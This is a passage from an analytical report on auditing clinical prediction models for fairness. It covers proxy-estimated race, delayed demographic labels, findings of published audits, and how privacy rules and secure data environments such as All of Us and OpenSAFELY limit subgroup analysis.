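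The C-statistic for Black enrollees in New England was 0.85, which is strong by the usual scale. It measures only whether Black enrollees tend to get higher probabilities than others, and does not account for how rare they are. When a group makes up less than 1% of the population, small probabilities assigned to hundreds of thousands of other people can add up to more than the number of people in the group.

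Sorbero and colleagues adjusted the probabilities to match self-reports across all enrollees, so the close match in the national totals was guaranteed. The regional results are a better test because the adjustment did not force them to match. In most regions, the estimates were within three percentage points of self-reports for every group. For a small group, however, an error of one or two points can exceed the group's share of enrollees.

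Such errors can affect real decisions. The insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts combines self-reports with estimates to judge how equitably physician groups treat patients. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care*, which used the insurer's data, had to rely on estimated race for 81% of members. In *Launching Financial Incentives for Physician Groups to Improve Equity of Care*, a member of one physician group put the mismatch between the insurer's labels and the group's own records at 20% to 30% for Hispanic patients and 49% for Black patients. This evidence is weak because it is one person's recollection of preliminary figures, but the group planned to track its performance with both sets of labels.

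### Why two groups are so hard to identify

Names are poor predictors of whether someone is American Indian, Alaska Native or multiracial. More than 90% of Americans named Garcia are Hispanic, but no common surname is as strong a predictor for these groups. In the 2010 census, American Indians and Alaska Natives made up no more than 1% of the people with any of the ten most common surnames, and multiracial people made up no more than 3%.

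Both groups are also small, and many of their members report their race differently at different times, so no proxy can match their answers consistently. On HealthCare.gov, multiracial enrollees made up 1.4% of records but were involved in more than half of all changes in self-reported race. Haas and colleagues suggest estimating the chance that a person would tick each racial category separately, because those answers were more consistent over time than a single combined category.

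The estimates can also undercount these groups even where they are relatively large. In the region that includes Oklahoma and Texas, 148,052 enrollees said they were American Indian or Alaska Native, but the probabilities added up to only 63,436. Sorbero and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions about either group from their estimates. They suggest adding tribal membership, which HealthCare.gov records because it affects the cost of care. The Chronic Conditions Warehouse guide permits cautious use of MBISG for American Indians and Alaska Natives, ideally with an effective sample of at least 300, but does not recommend using it for multiracial patients.

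Researchers often follow such advice by leaving both groups out, as in *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates*. That avoids publishing a bad estimate, but then nobody checks whether these patients are worse off, so they need an audit based on self-reported race.

Recorded race can also be wrong or missing. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, linked the primary care records of 5.86 million patients to their census answers. The medical record had no race for 19.3% of them and a different race for 8.0%. Some clinics offer fewer choices than the census, and some receptionists and clinicians guess a patient's race. Correcting the labels and filling in the missing ones changed the estimated rate of type 2 diabetes among Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders by 24%. When a proxy disagrees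 with the recorded race, the error may therefore be in the record, so an auditor should find out who filled in the race field before attributing the error to the proxy.

### When race reaches the record late

Sometimes race is missing from a record only because it hasn't been reported yet. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) studied 5.3 million adult patients at more than 1,000 US primary care practices, using a registry that dates every change to a record. They counted race as late if it was reported after the patient's date of birth had been reported, provided the practice had already started reporting race for other patients.

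Race was recorded late for 74% of patients, and more than half of all patients had a delay of at least 60 days. The published figures imply that race was recorded late for about 75% of White patients, 73% of Black and Asian patients, and 67% of Hispanic patients. Patients whose race was recorded late visited the practice nearly twice as often as the others and were less healthy. For example, 27% had hypertension, compared with 20% of the others. An audit that drops patients without a recorded race therefore drops many of the sicker ones.

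To measure the effect, the researchers took 1.8 million patients from the first quarter of 2018, only 59% of whom had a recorded race when the quarter ended. They calculated how common six diagnoses, tests and procedures were in each racial group, first using only the patients with a recorded race and then using everyone, once all the labels had arrived. The health data stayed the same, so any change came from the labels.

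| Level | Error in the early figures |
|---|---|
| National | 2.15 points on average in a group's rate, and 0.6 to 2.1 points in the gap between two groups, depending on the outcome |
| State | In 37 states, the average error in a group's rate was at least as large as the national one |
| Practice | 13% of the groups' rates were wrong by more than 10 points |

In Arkansas, early data showed almost no difference in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a gap of more than 5 points. Even nationally, early comparisons of electrocardiogram rates showed the gap in the wrong direction 14% of the time. Within three years, nearly all the labels had arrived and the average error in a group's rate was below 0.1 points. Delays mattered much less for patients from early 2019, so an auditor can't assume the 2018 errors apply to other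 years.

Gosciak and colleagues then tested whether BIFSG could have given better figures at the time. Its AUC ranged from 0.675 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients to 0.936 for Hispanic patients. Weighting patients by their BIFSG probabilities reduced the average error in the groups' rates for all six outcomes. But it significantly reduced the average error in the gaps between groups for only three: diabetes, electrocardiograms and a common blood sugar test. The weighted estimates were often too high for minority groups, but never for White patients.

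BIFSG can make each group's rate more accurate but the gap between groups less accurate, because errors in the same direction cancel out when an auditor subtracts one rate from another. Suppose that 30% of one group and 20% of another have hypertension, and the early data give 27% and 17%. Both rates are 3 points too low, but the 10-point gap is correct. If BIFSG changes the rates to 31% and 19%, each is within 1 point of the truth, but the gap grows to 12 points.

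The study measured gaps in health and care, not in a model's errors, and Gosciak and colleagues call for similar tests with predictive models. Hospitals may also record race faster than primary care practices. Still, a hospital that checks a new sepsis model after three months could get a different answer from one that waits two years. Gosciak and colleagues warn that a provider could exploit this to get a more favorable result. Auditors can guard against this by setting the audit date in advance and repeating the audit when more race labels are available.

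### What happens when proxy race goes into a regression

Auditors often use regression to compare groups after adjusting for differences such as age. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested the effect of using BIFSG estimates of race in such a regression. They studied car insurance rather than health care, but the statistical problem is the same.

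They took 1.85 million voters from 100 ZIP codes in North Carolina, where the voter file includes self-reported race. They gave each voter the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Then they assigned each voter the race with the highest BIFSG probability, which was correct for 81% of them. The table shows how much more each group paid than White voters, in dollars a month:

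| Group | Self-reported race | Predicted effect of mixing the groups | BIFSG race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |

The middle column shows what would happen if mislabeled voters paid the average premium for their true race. Each labeled group includes people of other races, which moves its average toward theirs. Miss rates would shift in the same way. Among Black and White voters, 77% of those labeled Black and 11% of those labeled White were Black. With the same labeling errors, a clinical model that missed 30% of Black patients and 10% of White patients would have miss rates of about 25% and 12% in the labeled groups, and the gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 13.

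The estimate for Black voters instead overstated the premium gap by 29%, because mislabeled voters were not typical of their race. BIFSG tends to assign people to the group that predominates where they live, which also affects their premiums. A Black voter in a mostly White area is therefore more likely to be labeled White and to pay what White neighbors pay.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a clinical model misses 30% of patients BIFSG labels Black and 10% of those it labels White, regardless of their true race. With North Carolina's numbers, the true miss rates would be 23% for Black patients and 11% for White patients. Using BIFSG labels would give a gap of 20 points instead of the true 12.

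Even after Xin and colleagues controlled for age, sex and the income, poverty and unemployment of each ZIP code, the premium gap for Black voters was $2.27 with BIFSG race, compared with $1.74 with self-reported race. The errors in the BIFSG labels were still correlated with the part of the premium that the regression did not explain.

The study's data probably led proxy race to overstate the gap, because two voters of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code had identical premiums whatever their race. A clinical model can treat such neighbors differently, which pushes the error toward understating the gap. The study is therefore strong evidence that proxy race can distort a regression in either direction, but a hospital can't use it to predict which direction to expect.

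Xin and colleagues also prove that mislabeling shrinks the overall spread between groups if equal numbers of people are mislabeled in each direction between any two groups and mislabeled people are otherwise typical of their race. Even the first condition fits their own data poorly, since 140,072 Black voters were labeled White but only 82,036 White voters were labeled Black.

They offer no correction of their own, but point to the bounds and the BIRDiE method described earlier, programs that learn a proxy's errors from records with known race, and trusted third parties that could hold the true labels. They recommend that an auditor without any of these treat a proxy-based regression as a diagnostic tool rather than a definitive measure of discrimination.

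### What is left after de-identification

These results come from files with full names and usually full addresses. An auditor working with Safe Harbor data has no names and at most the first three digits of the ZIP code.

Sorbero and colleagues could place a full address in its census block group, which is a subdivision of a census tract. In their experience, a nine-digit ZIP code works about as well. With only a five-digit ZIP code, they had to use the whole tract, which gives less accurate estimates. None of the studies above tested three-digit ZIP codes, but BISG's formula can be used to predict their effect.

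In the 2010 census, 48% of people with the surname Williams were Black and 46% were White, so the name alone hardly helps to distinguish Black people from White people. If the national population is 12% Black and 64% White, the probability that a person named Williams is Black rises to about 96% in a block group that is 80% Black and 20% White, and falls to about 23% in one that is 5% Black and 95% White. If both block groups are in a three-digit ZIP area with the same racial mix as the country, an auditor who knows only that area has to give everyone named Williams a probability of 48%.

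Losing addresses most weakens comparisons of Black and White patients, particularly in segregated cities such as Detroit, while losing surnames most weakens estimates for Hispanic and Asian patients, whose surnames are more distinctive. If both are missing, every patient in a three-digit ZIP code area gets the same probabilities, so the auditor can compare only areas.

Other fields can partly replace names. *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* used individual and census-tract data to estimate race and ethnicity for children with staph infections at two Atlanta hospitals. Safe Harbor would remove the census tract as well as names. The best methods got race right for 84% of the children and ethnicity for 91%, but did worst for Hispanic children and those in the "Other" race category. Overall accuracy is misleading for small groups. If 10% of patients are Hispanic, a program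 that labels nobody Hispanic is right 90% of the time.

Medicare's MBISG file avoids the problem because Medicare calculates the probabilities while it still has the names and addresses. For each patient, the file contains an encrypted number and six probabilities. Approved researchers can link these to claims under a data use agreement. Medicare still treats the file as identifiable, so a hospital that copied this design would need similar safeguards. According to the guide, MBISG is suitable for comparing groups but not for drawing conclusions about an individual's race.

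According to the guide, multiple imputation needs weaker assumptions than other ways of using the probabilities. The analyst creates several copies of the data, uses the probabilities to draw each person's race at random in each copy, and combines the results. Using only the most likely race is simpler but understates the uncertainty and undercounts small groups. Multiple imputation makes the margin of error more realistic, but it can't correct probabilities that are wrong for the patients a model misses.

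### Race predicted from clinical data

Clinical data may reveal race even when a release contains no names or places. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained deep-learning models to predict self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. The AUC for X-rays was between 0.91 and 0.99. Differences in body mass index, breast density or disease could not explain the models' performance.

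Wei Liao and Joel Voldman found a weaker version of the same effect in hospital records. They predicted race from measurements taken over time, such as vital signs and laboratory results, with an AUC of up to about 0.81. They could also predict race from the internal representations of models they had trained for other tasks.

An auditor could use such a program to estimate missing group labels without asking the hospital for names. Anyone else who has the data could do the same, which limits the privacy gained by deleting race from X-rays. However, a predicted race can be wrong and does not by itself identify anyone. Deleting race protects privacy more in a small table of predictions and outcomes, because the table has no images or laboratory results that could be used to infer race.

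A program that predicts race may use the same image or laboratory results as the model under audit. A blurred X-ray, or one from a patient with unusual anatomy, could cause both to fail, so the patients the model missed would also be the main ones given the wrong race label. Surname-based proxies mostly avoid this problem.

The 1,000-patient example shows how much this matters. Suppose the program assigns the wrong group to 10% of patients in each group, which means 80 of the 800 in A and 20 of the 200 in B. The errors in A are unrelated to the model's misses, but the 20 in B vary as shown below. The last column applies the correction for randomly flipped labels from the earlier section:

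| Which B patients the program labels A | Measured disparity | Disparity after correction |
|---|---|---|
| A typical mix: 6 missed and 14 flagged | 13.3 points | 20 points |
| Only patients the model missed | 6.0 points | 9.1 points |
| Only patients the model flagged | 16.4 points | 24.7 points |

The true disparity is 20 points, and the program is 90% accurate in every row. The correction works only in the first row because it requires the label errors to be unrelated to the model's errors. The auditor can't check this requirement from the program's overall accuracy and needs true labels for some missed and some flagged patients.

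### Neighborhood deprivation and personal circumstances

Income and education are missing from medical records even more often than race, so researchers often use data about the patient's neighborhood instead. The Area Deprivation Index ranks US neighborhoods by combining census measures of income, education, employment and housing. The Social Vulnerability Index, which Ouyang and colleagues linked to patients' addresses, is a similar score.

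These scores describe places, and some residents of deprived neighborhoods are not poor. Suppose that, among patients with the outcome, 50% of those in deprived areas are poor, compared with 10% elsewhere, and that a model misses 30% of poor patients and 10% of the rest wherever they live. The model then misses 20% of patients with the outcome in deprived areas and 12% elsewhere. An auditor who used the area as a proxy for personal poverty would report a gap of 8 percentage points, although the gap between poor and other patients is 20 points.

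A few area measures do not fully describe a place. In the North Carolina data, premiums depended only on ZIP code, age and sex. After Xin and colleagues controlled for age and sex, Black voters paid $2.55 a month more than White voters. Almost all of that gap must have come from differences between ZIP codes, yet controlling for ZIP-code income, poverty and unemployment reduced it only to $1.74. A racial gap that remains after an auditor adjusts for a deprivation score may therefore still come partly from where patients live.

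If the auditor's question is about places, such as whether a model misses more patients in areas with few clinics, the area is the right group label and no proxy is needed. A hospital can support that audit by sorting patients into a few broad bands of deprivation before it removes their addresses. Three-digit ZIP areas are too large for this sorting because they mix rich and poor neighborhoods. The auditor should report the result as a difference between areas, and ask for insurance type or another personal measure before drawing conclusions about poor patients.

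## What published audits of clinical models found and could not check

Researchers with access to patients' true group labels have found disparities in several clinical models. Each finding depended on one or two data fields, such as race or rural residence, and even these researchers did not check every group.

### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known case is a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. Those between the 55th and 96th percentiles could qualify with their doctor's support.

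*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared Black and White patients who had the same score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, and at the 97th percentile of scores they had 26% more chronic illnesses on average. The study covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

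The bias came from the developers' choice to predict health care costs. Black patients had less access to care, so they tended to cost less than White patients who were equally ill. Correcting the bias would have raised the Black share of the patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The top 3% of a sample this size is about 1,490 people, so the number of Black patients among them would have risen from roughly 260 to 690.

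Finding this bias required data on race, but those data alone were not enough. An auditor who had race, scores and costs, but no diagnoses, could have concluded that the score treated both groups alike, because it predicted costs, as its developers intended. Giving an auditor only the group label, prediction and outcome protects privacy well, but the audit works only if the outcome measures what matters to patients.

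### Age, deprivation and place in Scotland

Public Health Scotland calculates a score called SPARRA every month for about 80% of the Scottish population. It estimates each person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next year, and family doctors use it to plan preventive care. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) audited the version in use since 2012 using the records of about 4.3 million people, counting either an emergency admission or a death within the year as an event.

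| Groups compared | People | AUC | Group with more events among low-scoring people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 and over / 25 and under | 884,000 / 1,100,000 | 0.76 / 0.71 | 65 and over |
| Men / women | 1,946,000 / 2,340,000 | 0.77 / 0.78 | Men, by a very small margin |
| Most / least deprived fifth of areas | 923,000 / 803,000 | 0.77 / 0.77 | Most deprived |
| Urban / rural | 3,571,000 / 713,000 | 0.78 / 0.76 | Urban |
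| Mainland / island | 4,204,000 / 80,000 | 0.77 / 0.78 | Mainland |
| White / non-white | 2,862,000 / 933,000 | 0.71 / 0.70 | White |

The age gap in the last column was more than 10 percentage points at some thresholds, while the urban–rural gap was never more than about 1 point.

The last column gives the share of people below the threshold who went on to have an event. Thoma and colleagues call this a false-negative rate, but statisticians call it the false omission rate. It differs from the miss rate and can rank groups in the opposite order. The Boston sepsis model had its highest miss rate in the youngest patients, but among patients without an alert, about 0.4% of those under 34 had sepsis, compared with about 3.6% of those over 69, because sepsis is much rarer in the young. The SPARRA results therefore don't show that the score misses a larger share of older people's admissions.

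The audit is a good example of how to study place without releasing addresses. Public Health Scotland used postcodes to classify each person's home as urban or rural, and as mainland or island. The data for the analysis included these two classifications but not the postcodes. The researchers also needed age, sex and deprivation to interpret the results. Adjusting for all three narrowed the urban–rural gap and widened the mainland–island gap.

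The ethnicity results are much weaker. Ethnicity was missing for 11.5% of people, whose average age was 62, compared with about 41 for those with a recorded ethnicity. Some of the ethnicity data came from the COVID-19 vaccination program, but the audit used scores from May 2016. People who died before the program began could not have had their ethnicity recorded that way, so the comparison probably leaves out many of those with the worst outcomes. This may be why the AUC was about 0.70 in both ethnic groups but 0.77 overall.

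The size of the non-white group also conflicts with the paper's description of its cohort. The group makes up about a quarter of the people with a recorded ethnicity, yet the paper describes the cohort as whiter than Scotland as a whole, where far fewer than a quarter of people are non-white.

The researchers merged all non-white groups because some were small, but merging can hide important differences between them. *Assessment of health care, hospital admissions, and mortality by ethnicity*, a study of 4.6 million people in Scotland, found that avoidable hospital admissions were about 40% higher among Pakistani men and women than in the white Scottish population. An audit that only separates white from non-white people can't show whether SPARRA predicts avoidable admissions well for Pakistani people.

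Thoma and colleagues do not recommend changing the score to equalize its errors. They found it well calibrated in nearly all groups, so a doctor with room for 100 patients can expect to include the most who will later be admitted by choosing those with the highest scores. Replacing any of them with a lower-scoring patient from another group would reduce the expected number of later admissions among the 100.

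This argument is sound if the aim is to find admissions, but doctors also want to prevent them, and some are easier to prevent than others. In the most deprived areas, for example, accidents and other external causes accounted for a larger share of admissions among people with scores below 10% than among everyone admitted. The audit also did not examine how doctors used the scores, so it can't show whether any group received less help.

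### Colorectal cancer models with and without race

After surgery for colorectal cancer, doctors can use a patient's risk of recurrence to decide how closely to monitor them. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, built models of this risk from the records of 4,230 patients in Southern California. One model left out race, and another included it and let its effect vary with cancer stage. Both flagged patients with a predicted three-year risk of 5% or more.

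| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,249 | 554 | 937 | 490 |
| Miss rate without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Miss rate with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False-alarm rate without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False-alarm rate with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |

The overall miss rate was almost the same in both models, 7.2% without race and 7.3% with it. Including race shifted misses from the three minority groups to White patients and gave the minority groups more false alarms, but an auditor without race labels would have seen no reason to prefer either model.

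Calibration shows the same problem. A calibration slope of 1 means predicted risks are neither too spread out nor too close together. The model without race had a slope of 1.00 overall but 1.51 among Black patients, so it tended to overestimate risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimate it for high-risk ones. Including race lowered the slope among Black patients to 1.09.

The miss rates are less certain than the table suggests. Khor and colleagues measure bias as the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. This gap can't be negative, so a confidence interval above zero proves little. When they fitted a separate model for each group, the estimated gap was 1.2 points, which falls outside its own 95% interval of 1.7 to 13.1. For the model without race, a simple calculation puts the gap between Hispanic and White patients at 9 points, with an interval of about 3 to 15. That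 is reasonable evidence of a real difference, though weaker than it looks because this was the largest gap among six possible pairs.

The audit also raises doubts about using any of these models for Hispanic patients. The researchers calculated net benefit, which gives credit for correct flags and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. At a 5% threshold, the penalty for a false alarm is 1/19 of the credit for a correct flag. Across all patients, the model without race achieved 65.4% of the highest possible net benefit, while monitoring everyone closely achieved 59.8%. But among Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone closely achieved 67.5%, more than any of the four models tested. The difference was small and could be due to chance, but an auditor without race labels would have had no reason to look for it.

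### An end-of-life model and very small groups

In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) audited two models at Stanford that predict death within a year. The models could help doctors decide which seriously ill patients to talk to first about the care they would want near the end of life, which is called advance care planning. To avoid waiting for deaths, the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within one year, or two years in primary care. An answer of "no" counted as the outcome, so a "miss" means the model disagreed with the doctor.

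In primary care, the researchers tested the End-of-Life Index from Epic, the company behind the sepsis model described earlier. They had answers for 338 patients and compared them in ten-year age bands. These were the results for patients over 60:

| Age | Patients whose death would not surprise their doctor | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 to 70 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 71 to 80 | 15 | 14 | 93% |
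| 81 to 90 | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| 91 to 100 | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| All four bands | 59 | 37 | 63% |

A release with a single category for everyone over 60 would show only the 63%. A ban on publishing counts from 1 to 10 would have the same effect, because each of the four bands has either 1 to 10 missed patients or 1 to 10 flagged ones.

The same model, run at a higher threshold on cancer inpatients, missed 73% of the patients whose death would not have surprised their doctor. It missed 20 of the 22 Hispanic patients in this group whose race was recorded as "Other", including all 13 men. The published 95% interval for the share of these men flagged is 0% to 0%, which wrongly suggests certainty. The Bayesian calculation described earlier for small samples gives a miss rate for the men between about 77% and nearly 100%.

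Even that range is probably too narrow. The researchers counted hospital stays, and some patients had more than one, so the 13 cases may represent fewer than 13 men. They also examined many subgroups, which makes it more likely that at least one would show an extreme result by chance. The finding is a good reason to collect more data, but it doesn't show how the model performs for Hispanic men in general.

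The hospital ran the Epic model daily, but the researchers could not retrieve past predictions and had to use a single set from June 2021. The doctors gave their answers about cancer patients later, between August 2021 and March 2022. A patient whose illness had worsened since June would count as missed even if a current prediction would have raised an alert. Hospitals can avoid this problem by storing each prediction when the model makes it.

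The audits took an average of 115 hours of work in each of three departments, spread over 8 to 10 months. Processing and analyzing the data took 48 hours, requesting the doctors' answers took 24, and arranging gifts of chocolate to encourage replies took another 24. Lu and colleagues estimate that they could repeat an audit in about 75 hours. A large hospital can spare the staff time, but much of the work went into obtaining outcomes, and having more demographic data would not have reduced that work.

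### Diabetes models and public survey data

Some audits need no special access. *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms* (Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues, 2023) tested three models on a public US health survey that includes self-reported race. The sample had 8,674 White and 1,313 Black adults.

One of the models, the Framingham Offspring Risk Score, predicted that 7% of White adults and 6% of Black adults surveyed in 1999–2000 would develop diabetes within eight years. National records for the period show about 5% and 8%. Combining the two groups in their sample proportions gives a predicted rate of about 6.9% and an observed rate of about 5.4%. An auditor without race data would see a modest overestimate and miss that the model underestimated risk for Black adults.

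Cronjé and colleagues compared average predictions for survey participants with national rates, so they could not calculate miss rates. This is weaker evidence than a study that follows the same people over time. They also left out every other racial group.

### What privacy rules would have hidden

The next table applies two American rules described earlier to these findings: Safe Harbor, which leaves race and sex in the data, and the ban on publishing counts from 1 to 10. It also includes the 2026 audit of the Boston sepsis model.

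| Model | Patients | Disparity | Field needed | What the rules would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-help score | 49,618 | 26% more chronic illness in Black patients at the same score | Race, with diagnoses | Leave it visible |
| SPARRA | 4.3 million | Up to about 1 point between urban and rural residents | Rural residence | Hide it, unless an expert approves a rural column |
| Colorectal cancer, without race as an input | 4,230 | 12.0% of Hispanic and 3.1% of White patients missed | Race | Probably hide the miss rates of three groups |
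| End-of-Life Index, primary care | 338 | 93% missed at ages 71 to 80, 19% above 90 | Age | Hide the rate in every band over 60 |
| Framingham diabetes score | 9,987 | Risk too high for White adults, too low for Black adults | Race | Leave it visible |
| Boston sepsis alert | 31,951 hospitalizations | 65% missed under age 34, 33% over 69 | Age | Leave it visible |

For the colorectal model, published recurrence rates imply about 15 missed Hispanic patients but only six or seven in each of the other groups.

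Safe Harbor alone would have hidden only the difference by place. The ban on small counts would have hidden more, especially where the model missed few patients or the groups were small. If the data holder had removed race for its own reasons, every finding about race would also have disappeared.

### An audit that data controllers blocked

The organizations responsible for a set of hospital records in Scotland made such a decision. Guellil, Andres and colleagues (2026), in *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, trained programs to find 12 conditions common in old age, such as falls, frailty and delirium, in the text of 2,040 discharge summaries. These programs don't predict risk, but their output could feed into models that do, and they can miss a condition more often in one group than in another.

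The researchers could read the summaries in a secure research environment, but the data controllers did not let them link the documents to patient identifiers, out of concern that this could identify the patients. The researchers therefore could not compare performance by age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation or any other demographic group. These comparisons mattered because earlier studies had found that the language in medical notes can vary with a patient's race and ethnicity.

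The restriction also weakened the main results. The 2,040 summaries came from only 200 patients, about ten each. Researchers normally put all of a patient's documents in either the training set or the test set. Guellil and colleagues did not know which documents belonged to the same person, so some patients probably appeared in both sets. The programs may therefore look more accurate than they are.

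The data controllers could have solved both problems without directly identifying anyone. A random number for each patient would have linked that patient's documents, and broad columns for age and sex would have allowed a basic audit. Such columns carry some risk with only 200 patients, but the researchers were already reading detailed medical summaries under supervision. The sample would still have been too small for most ethnic comparisons.

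The project's funding and its access to the data have since ended, so completing the audit would require more than new permission. The researchers plan to apply their method to discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, the Boston database described earlier, which records patients' sex and race. That could show whether the programs work equally well for different groups in Boston, but not in Scotland.

Blocked audits are probably underreported, because a team that can't get the data usually has nothing to publish. This case is known because its researchers had other results to report. Missing fields also limited the audits that went ahead. For example, the SPARRA data had no self-identified gender, so the researchers could not check how the score works for transgender people.

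### Researchers who had the labels and did not use them

Privacy rules explain only part of the shortage of audits. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 widely cited articles on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19. None of the articles evaluated fairness metrics, such as the difference in miss rates between groups.

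Many of the articles' authors had the necessary data:

| | Cardiovascular disease | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 23 | 22 |
| Had data on race or ethnicity | 14 | 10 |
| Built separate models for men and women | 6 | 2 |
| Reported a fairness metric | 0 | 0 |

Most of the other articles used sex as an input, so they already had the data needed to compare error rates between men and women. Seven of the COVID-19 articles on general populations had no data on race or ethnicity. Three of these cited a lack of diverse data, one assumed that everyone was White, and three did not comment.

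Rountree and colleagues found that researchers compared measures such as the AUC between groups fairly often but rarely discussed what the differences meant for fairness. Comparing AUCs is also no substitute for comparing miss rates. The review covered only two diseases and favored highly cited articles, some of them from 2013, before fairness metrics were common. It is good evidence of this gap in influential research, but it does not estimate how often hospitals audit their models today.

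Rountree and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a lack of diverse data and to uncertainty about how to use fairness metrics. Lu and colleagues asked ten Stanford staff what prevents routine audits and got similar answers. Eight named poor demographic data, and five named a lack of access to data, which can result from privacy restrictions.

A lack of diversity is a good explanation for small studies, but not for the largest ones. One cardiovascular study in the review used more than 9 million patient records, and over 85% of the patients were White or had no recorded ethnicity. In that dataset, even 1% of patients is about 90,000 people.

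## Ways to audit full data without releasing it

An auditor needs exact ages, addresses or races only while calculating the results, and the finished audit can be a few rows of error rates. A data holder can therefore keep these fields under its own control and still allow a full audit. It can supervise outside researchers, run the audit itself, or use encryption so that nobody sees the labels and the predictions together.

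### Three levels of detail in All of Us

All of Us is a US research program that collects health records, surveys and genetic data from volunteers, with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Anyone can open its public tier, which contains only summary counts. The registered and controlled tiers contain a record for each participant. Researchers can use them only after their institution has signed an agreement and they have proved their identity and completed training. All of Us' *Data Access Framework* and *Accessing geolocation data* set out what each tier contains:

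| | Public | Registered | Controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Counts, rounded up to a multiple of 20 | Individual records | Individual records |
| Age | Ten-year bands, then 90 and over | Nobody over 89 | Exact, including over 89 |
| Place | State or census region | State, hidden if it has 200 or fewer participants | First three ZIP digits |
| Race | Counts by race and ethnicity | Less common races merged, subgroups removed | More specific demographic data |

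An auditor can't study patients over 89 in the registered tier, because All of Us removes them instead of merging them into one category. The controlled tier includes their exact ages, so an auditor could check whether a model's performance changes at 95. NIH also describes this tier's demographic data as more specific, which might let an auditor study ethnic groups that the registered tier merges.

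All of Us alters location data even in its controlled tier. It replaces the ZIP code of anyone in a sparsely populated ZIP area with that of a randomly chosen neighboring area, and it provides no usable ZIP code for American Indian and Alaska Native participants. They made up 26,728 of the 633,547 participants in version 8 of the controlled data, or about 4%. Auditors can't use these ZIP codes to compare Native patients in different parts of a state, however many have the outcome. All of Us' *Glossary Agreements and Policy Terms* describes a newer level, Controlled Tier Plus, with more sensitive and detailed data for specialized projects that complete extra application steps.

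Researchers analyze the records in an online workspace and may take out only aggregate results. They can bring in their own software, so an auditor could run a clinical model there. But the program's code of conduct forbids linking participants to data from other sources, so the auditor could not add the alerts that a hospital originally issued for them. The auditor would have to rerun the model, and the results would describe the program's volunteers rather than that hospital's patients.

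### Sending code to the data in OpenSAFELY

All of Us lets approved researchers look at individual records, but OpenSAFELY does not. OpenSAFELY is an English platform, built at the University of Oxford, for analyzing family doctors' records and other data that the health service controls. The records stay with the companies that already store them, according to OpenSAFELY, and the researcher's code goes to the records. The Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford institute that helps run the platform, describes most of the process:

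1. The researcher writes the analysis code and tests it on randomly generated dummy data.
2. The researcher publishes the code online, and the platform runs it on the real records.
3. A public dashboard lists what ran, when it ran and who requested it.
4. The researcher views the results, mostly tables and graphs, inside the secure system.
5. Two output checkers decide whether the results can leave.

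The public code is useful in an audit because readers can see whether the auditor tried several thresholds or groupings and reported only one.

The platform suits simple formulas much better than machine-learning models. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Methods Policy* bars neural networks, random forests and gradient boosting without exceptional permission, and bars users from importing data. An auditor could write a point score or regression formula into the code if the records contained its inputs, but could not test a typical machine-learning model or upload a hospital's stored alerts. These limits reflect computing demands, privacy risks and the difficulty of checking complicated outputs, so other operators can set different rules. Genomics England runs a similar environment for genetic research, and its *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* lets researchers import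 a trained model after review and take out its test results.

Another obstacle is that OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* forbids results that could identify a medical practice, a local authority or any smaller area. An auditor could report the miss rate for all rural patients but could not name the district where a model fails.

### When output checks hide small groups

Output checkers compare each result with a set of rules before it leaves a secure research environment. The most important rule for an audit is the minimum count, which varies between systems. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* requires researchers to withhold counts of 7 or fewer and round the rest to the nearest 5. HBS (2026), which provides access to health data in Northern Ireland, does not release counts below 10. All of Us' *Data and Statistics Dissemination Policy* forbids publishing any count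 from 1 to 20.

| System | Smallest count allowed | Patients with the outcome needed to report a 10% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSAFELY | 8, before rounding | 80 |
| HBS | 10 | 100 |
| Medicare data | 11 | 110 |
| All of Us | 21 | 210 |

The Boston sepsis model flagged 19 of the 54 patients under 34 who had sepsis. The All of Us rule would suppress that count, which would also hide the highest miss rate of any age band. The other three rules would allow the count to be published. All of Us accepts tables that give the overall total and withhold the subgroup counts, but those counts are the findings of an audit.

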